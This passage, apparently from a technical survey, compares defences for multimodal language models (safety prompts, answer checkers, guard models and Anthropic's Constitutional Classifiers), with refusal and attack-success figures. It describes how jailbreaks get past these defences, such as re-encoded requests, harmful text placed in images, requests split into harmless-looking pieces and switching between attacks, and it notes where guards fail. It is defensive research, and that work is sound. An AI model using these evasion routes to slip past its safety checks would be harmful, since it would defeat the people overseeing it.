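An operator who can't change the decoding can add safety instructions to the prompt, check and rewrite finished answers, or screen requests and answers with a separate classifier. Unlike CASA, SafeCoDe and SafeSteer, these options can protect a closed model that returns only text. In published tests, they usually either refuse more harmless requests than conditional decoding or slow responses more. The main exception is Anthropic's classifier system, which rarely refuses harmless requests and adds little computation, but its published results cover only a narrow range of harms.

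### Safety prompts

AdaShield's adaptive version estimates how risky a request is, retrieves a suitable safety instruction and puts it in front of the prompt. Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP) appends a passage that steers the model away from answering jailbreaks. The simpler Self-Remind reminds the model to answer responsibly. None of these methods changes the model's weights or decoding.

Liu and colleagues compared all three with SafeCoDe on Qwen3-VL-32B. The table shows how often the model refused or gave a warning. The first four columns come from MSSBench.

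| Defence | Dangerous chat scenes | Safe chat scenes | Dangerous physical tasks | Safe physical tasks | MOSSBench (all harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 4.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 23.7% |
| Self-Remind | 38.9% | 21.4% | 36.7% | 23.3% | 22.1% |
| DPP | 55.4% | 29.1% | 8.9% | 11.1% | 37.3% |
| AdaShield | 31.8% | 18.3% | 84.4% | 71.1% | 37.0% |
| SafeCoDe | 37.0% | 6.0% | 35.6% | 6.7% | 6.3% |

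DPP caught more of the dangerous chat scenes than SafeCoDe did, and AdaShield caught many more of the dangerous physical tasks. But both did so by making the model more cautious about everything. In chat, DPP multiplied the odds of refusal by 8.5 for dangerous scenes and 8.2 for safe ones. On physical tasks, AdaShield multiplied them by 43 for dangerous tasks and 42 for safe ones. In chat, AdaShield raised the odds more for safe scenes (by a factor of 4.5) than for dangerous ones (3.2).

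A likely reason is that an instruction to be careful gives the model no new information about the scene, whereas SafeCoDe's image contrast and verdict do.

Safety prompts can reduce the usefulness of commercial models just as much. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested SAGE, a defence that wraps the user's message in safety instructions, on 100 harmless text requests. Refusals rose from 4% to 59% for GPT-4o mini, from 11% to 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 3% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

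They also tried SAGE as a system prompt against disguised harmful requests. On Flash-Lite, it cut attack success from 54% to 4% when the request arrived as text, but only from 34% to 33% when it arrived as a picture.

Some newer defences try to make a safety prompt more reliable by working inside the model. In *GuardAlign*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for image regions that resemble unsafe content, then shift the model's attention toward the safety prompt at several layers so that the prompt keeps influencing the model throughout the answer. They report that this cut unsafe responses by up to 39% on one benchmark, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary picture questions. The method needs no training, but operators with only text access can't use it.

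A safety prompt can also supplement conditional decoding, as it does in CASA and CoCA.

### Checking and rewriting the answer

ECSO and MLLM-Protector both check an answer only after it is complete. If the answer fails ECSO's self-check, the model answers again from a description of the picture, because its safety training works better on text. MLLM-Protector adds a detector with 3 billion parameters and a rewriter with 7 billion.

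Zeng and colleagues measured what both cost in speed and in scores on MM-Vet. The speeds are for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Defence | Training | Tokens per second | MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5 | MM-Vet, Qwen2.5-VL | MM-Vet, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.89 | 31.0 | 57.5 | 46.6 |
| ECSO | None | 29.00 | 27.9 | 16.1 | 47.5 |
| MLLM-Protector | 15 hours | 47.39 | 22.4 | 39.0 | 41.9 |
| SafeSteer | 0.03 hours | 92.97 | 27.6 | 52.2 | 56.0 |

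ECSO multiplied the time per token by about 3.4, and MLLM-Protector roughly doubled it. The wait for the first word grows even more, because the user sees nothing until the whole answer has passed the check.

ECSO's score of 16.1 on Qwen2.5-VL is probably not typical of the method. To lower the score that far, ECSO would have had to spoil answers that earned at least 72% of the model's original score. But the same model refused 21.33% of VLGuard's harmless requests both with and without ECSO, which suggests that ECSO hardly intervened. On Qwen3-VL, ECSO left the MM-Vet score almost unchanged. A fault in how the test code interpreted Qwen2.5-VL's verdicts on its own answers would explain this pattern, although Zeng and colleagues don't discuss it.

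MLLM-Protector reduces usefulness more consistently. It lowered the MM-Vet score of all three models and raised their refusal rate on VLGuard's harmless requests by 3 to 6 percentage points. Both of the models it adds process only text, so the second has to rewrite answers about a picture without access to the picture.

Checking a finished answer has one clear advantage over CASA and SafeCoDe, because it can catch harm that appears late. The tests by Zeng and colleagues could hardly show this because the answers were short.

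ECSO also failed to stop one kind of disguised harmful request when it was sent as text alone. In tests on Flash-Lite by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, these requests succeeded 83% of the time both with and without ECSO. When the researchers attached an unrelated picture to the same requests, ECSO cut the rate to 10%, and a blank image worked nearly as well. They infer that ECSO runs its safety check only when the input includes an image.

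Attaching a picture to every request is not a solution, because it raised Flash-Lite's refusals of harmless requests from 11% to 78%. The researchers then attached one only when a detector classified the text as disguised. This kept those refusals at 11%, but the detector caught only 12% to 16% of texts disguised in another way. Running ECSO's check on every answer, with or without a picture, would be a more direct fix.

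### Separate guard models

A guard model is a classifier used to decide whether to block a request or an answer. *OmniSafeBench-MM* notes that guards are easy to move from one multimodal model to another but can add delay. Unlike CASA's label, a guard's output doesn't depend on the hidden states of the model it protects.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) reported the best results so far for multimodal guards. Its 8-billion-parameter guard beat the previous best by about 4% in F1, a score that combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The guard can judge the picture alone, the request with its picture, or the answer in context. It gives one of five risk levels and a continuous score rather than a yes or no, so an operator can set different thresholds for different products.

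The training data contains 1.5 million examples. Wang, Zhu and colleagues labelled the requests and answers by running three existing guards on each, and the guards often disagreed. They assigned the top and bottom levels only when all three guards agreed, and used the middle levels for disputed cases. This makes good use of disagreement, but if all three guards miss the same kind of harm, the new guard learns to label it safe. Human reviewers judged 94.3% of a sample of 4,500 examples to be correct. This limits how common such errors can be overall, but they could still be common in rare kinds of attack.

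#### Requests in a disguised form

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) studied one such weakness. It tested five guards on re-encoded requests, which are harmful requests that an attacker has rewritten in another form of expression or moved into a picture. The tests used 11 attacks, and the guards protected Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

Four of the guards process only text, so they missed nearly all requests whose harmful words were in the picture. The researchers had the protected model transcribe each picture, then gave the transcript to the guard. The next table shows how many percentage points this added to each guard's blocking rate on pictures, with Qwen2.5-VL as the protected model.

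| Guard | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | +84 | +69 |
| Qwen3Guard | +80 | +70 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | +70 | +9 |
| ThinkGuard | +69 | +26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, which already sees images | +17 | +28 |

Adding transcription is a worthwhile trade-off for LlamaGuard-3, but with it WildGuard and Qwen3Guard also blocked most of the harmless pictures. An operator should therefore measure how often a particular guard blocks harmful and harmless pictures before adding transcription.

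A real attacker can try several kinds of disguise, so the researchers counted a request as broken if any of the attacks worked. With $s_a(b)=1$ when attack $a$ succeeds on request $b$, and $|B|$ requests in total, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{ens} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b}\max_a s_a(b)$$

With the best single guard on Qwen2.5-VL, the average attack succeeded on about 17% of requests, but at least one of the 11 attacks succeeded on 66%. That second figure would have been about 17% if all the attacks had succeeded on the same requests, and about 87% if they had succeeded independently. The papers on CASA, Immune and SafeSteer report a separate rate for each attack or an average, so their figures also understate what an attacker who switches methods could achieve.

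Zhang, Wang and colleagues then had the protected model restate each request in plain language before the guard read it. This defeated most of the attacks individually, but their combined success rate on Qwen2.5-VL was still 68%. Having the guard screen the original text as well reduced the combined rate to between 43% and 69%, depending on the guard, but most guards then refused 83% to 91% of harmless requests.

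No configuration in the main experiment brought the combined rate to 40% or less while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests. Combining defences from different families lowered attack success more than any of these configurations did, but it refused far too many requests to be deployed. The researchers tried that combination with only one guard and one protected model.

These refusal rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic. The harmless requests came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of requests that resemble harmful ones, and the undefended models already refused 26% and 60% of them. The attack results are more worrying, because the suite was limited to eleven fixed attacks and an attacker could invent a new one.

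In principle, conditional decoding has an advantage against such requests. The protected model must interpret a disguised request to answer it, so its hidden states may contain evidence that a separate guard never extracts. CASA's success on spelled-out audio, where the model has to assemble the harmful word, is consistent with this. But some of that interpretation may happen only as the model writes its answer, after CASA has assigned its label. Testing CASA, SafeSteer and a good guard on the same 11 attacks would measure this advantage.

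#### Blocking or steering

SafeCoDe's judge is already close to a guard, and an operator could instead use it to block every request it labels unsafe. On MSSBench, GPT-4o's verdicts were correct more often than the answers they influenced (73% against 65%), so following the verdict directly would probably work better there than using it to adjust the logits.

Steering may still be better for harmless requests that look alarming. Blocking refuses every harmless request that the judge wrongly flags, whereas a modest change in logits sometimes leaves the answer intact. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the judge wrongly flags MOSSBench's requests, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

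### Classifiers in a deployed system

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced separate classifiers for requests and answers, trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. A prototype refused too many harmless requests, but an updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%.

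The first-generation defence judged requests and answers separately, so attackers could spread a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces or have the model disguise its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, in batches as the model writes. This made the defence stronger, but it needed about 50% more compute than the first generation.

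They recovered the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a share $q$ reaches the second stage, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

In an early version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the average compute per exchange is 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The final system's first stage is instead a linear probe on the model's own hidden states, which adds almost no compute. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges. That would lower the average to about 0.055, which fits the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.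 The system combines the scores of the probe and an external classifier to make the final decision.

This probe uses the same kind of evidence as SafeSteer's, but a false alarm does much less damage because it only triggers a closer check. Cunningham and colleagues also average the probe's logits over several tokens during training, so that one misleading token can't get a whole exchange flagged.

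The final system adds about 1% to computing costs and flags 0.05% of production traffic, or 1 exchange in 2,000. Anthropic calls the 0.05% figure a refusal rate from a month of deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues describe the deployment as a "shadow deployment", which normally means the classifier runs on real traffic without affecting the replies. Either way, the figure is better evidence about everyday use than any test of conditional decoding. MOSSBench's 300 requests are far too few to measure a rate that low.

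The low rate is partly due to the system's narrow scope. In the published tests, the classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few ordinary requests resemble requests for such help. MM-SafetyBench also covers fraud, hate speech and other harms that are harder to distinguish from everyday questions.

Anthropic also paid people to try to break the system, a kind of test missing from the CASA, SafeCoDe and SafeSteer papers. In over 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability and no method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. The first generation had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the expected number in 198,000 attempts is 3.7, with about a 12% chance of no more than one, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Experts outside the reward programme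 used automated tools and considerable effort to find methods that worked across the questions against the earlier cascade, which had no probes.

Anthropic's announcement of the newer system doesn't mention images, so these results may not apply to harmful words in a picture.

Neither Anthropic's accounts of its classifiers nor the CASA paper reports a deployed product that uses a label-first design. Anthropic lists feeding classifier signals into response generation as a direction for future research. Most of the CASA team works at Amazon Web Services, but their paper describes experiments on the open model Qwen2.5-Omni. Other developers may use such a design without having published it.

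### The options side by side

| Defence | Access needed | Training needed | What the check sees | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaShield, DPP | The prompt | None for the protected model | No separate check | Many refusals of harmless requests |
| ECSO | Text in and out | None | The complete answer | Slow, and no help with text-only requests |
| MLLM-Protector | Text out | 15 hours for two added models | The complete answer, without the picture | Worse answers to harmless questions |
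| Guard model | Requests, answers or both | None if the operator uses an existing guard | The request, and in some guards the picture or answer | Re-encoded requests |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Hidden states and the answer as it grows | A probe and a classifier | The request and the answer together | Narrow scope, with no published image results |
| CASA | Weights and hidden states | About 16,000 pairs | Hidden states for the request | Situational harm is out of scope, and over-refusal is unmeasured |
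| SafeCoDe | Logits | None | The picture, its caption and the question | Correct verdicts often fail to change the answer |
| SafeSteer | Logits and hidden states | A probe fitted to 400 prompts | Hidden states for each candidate word | Models with little safety training |
| Immune | Logits | None with an existing reward model | The question and the growing answer, without the picture | Harm that only the picture reveals |
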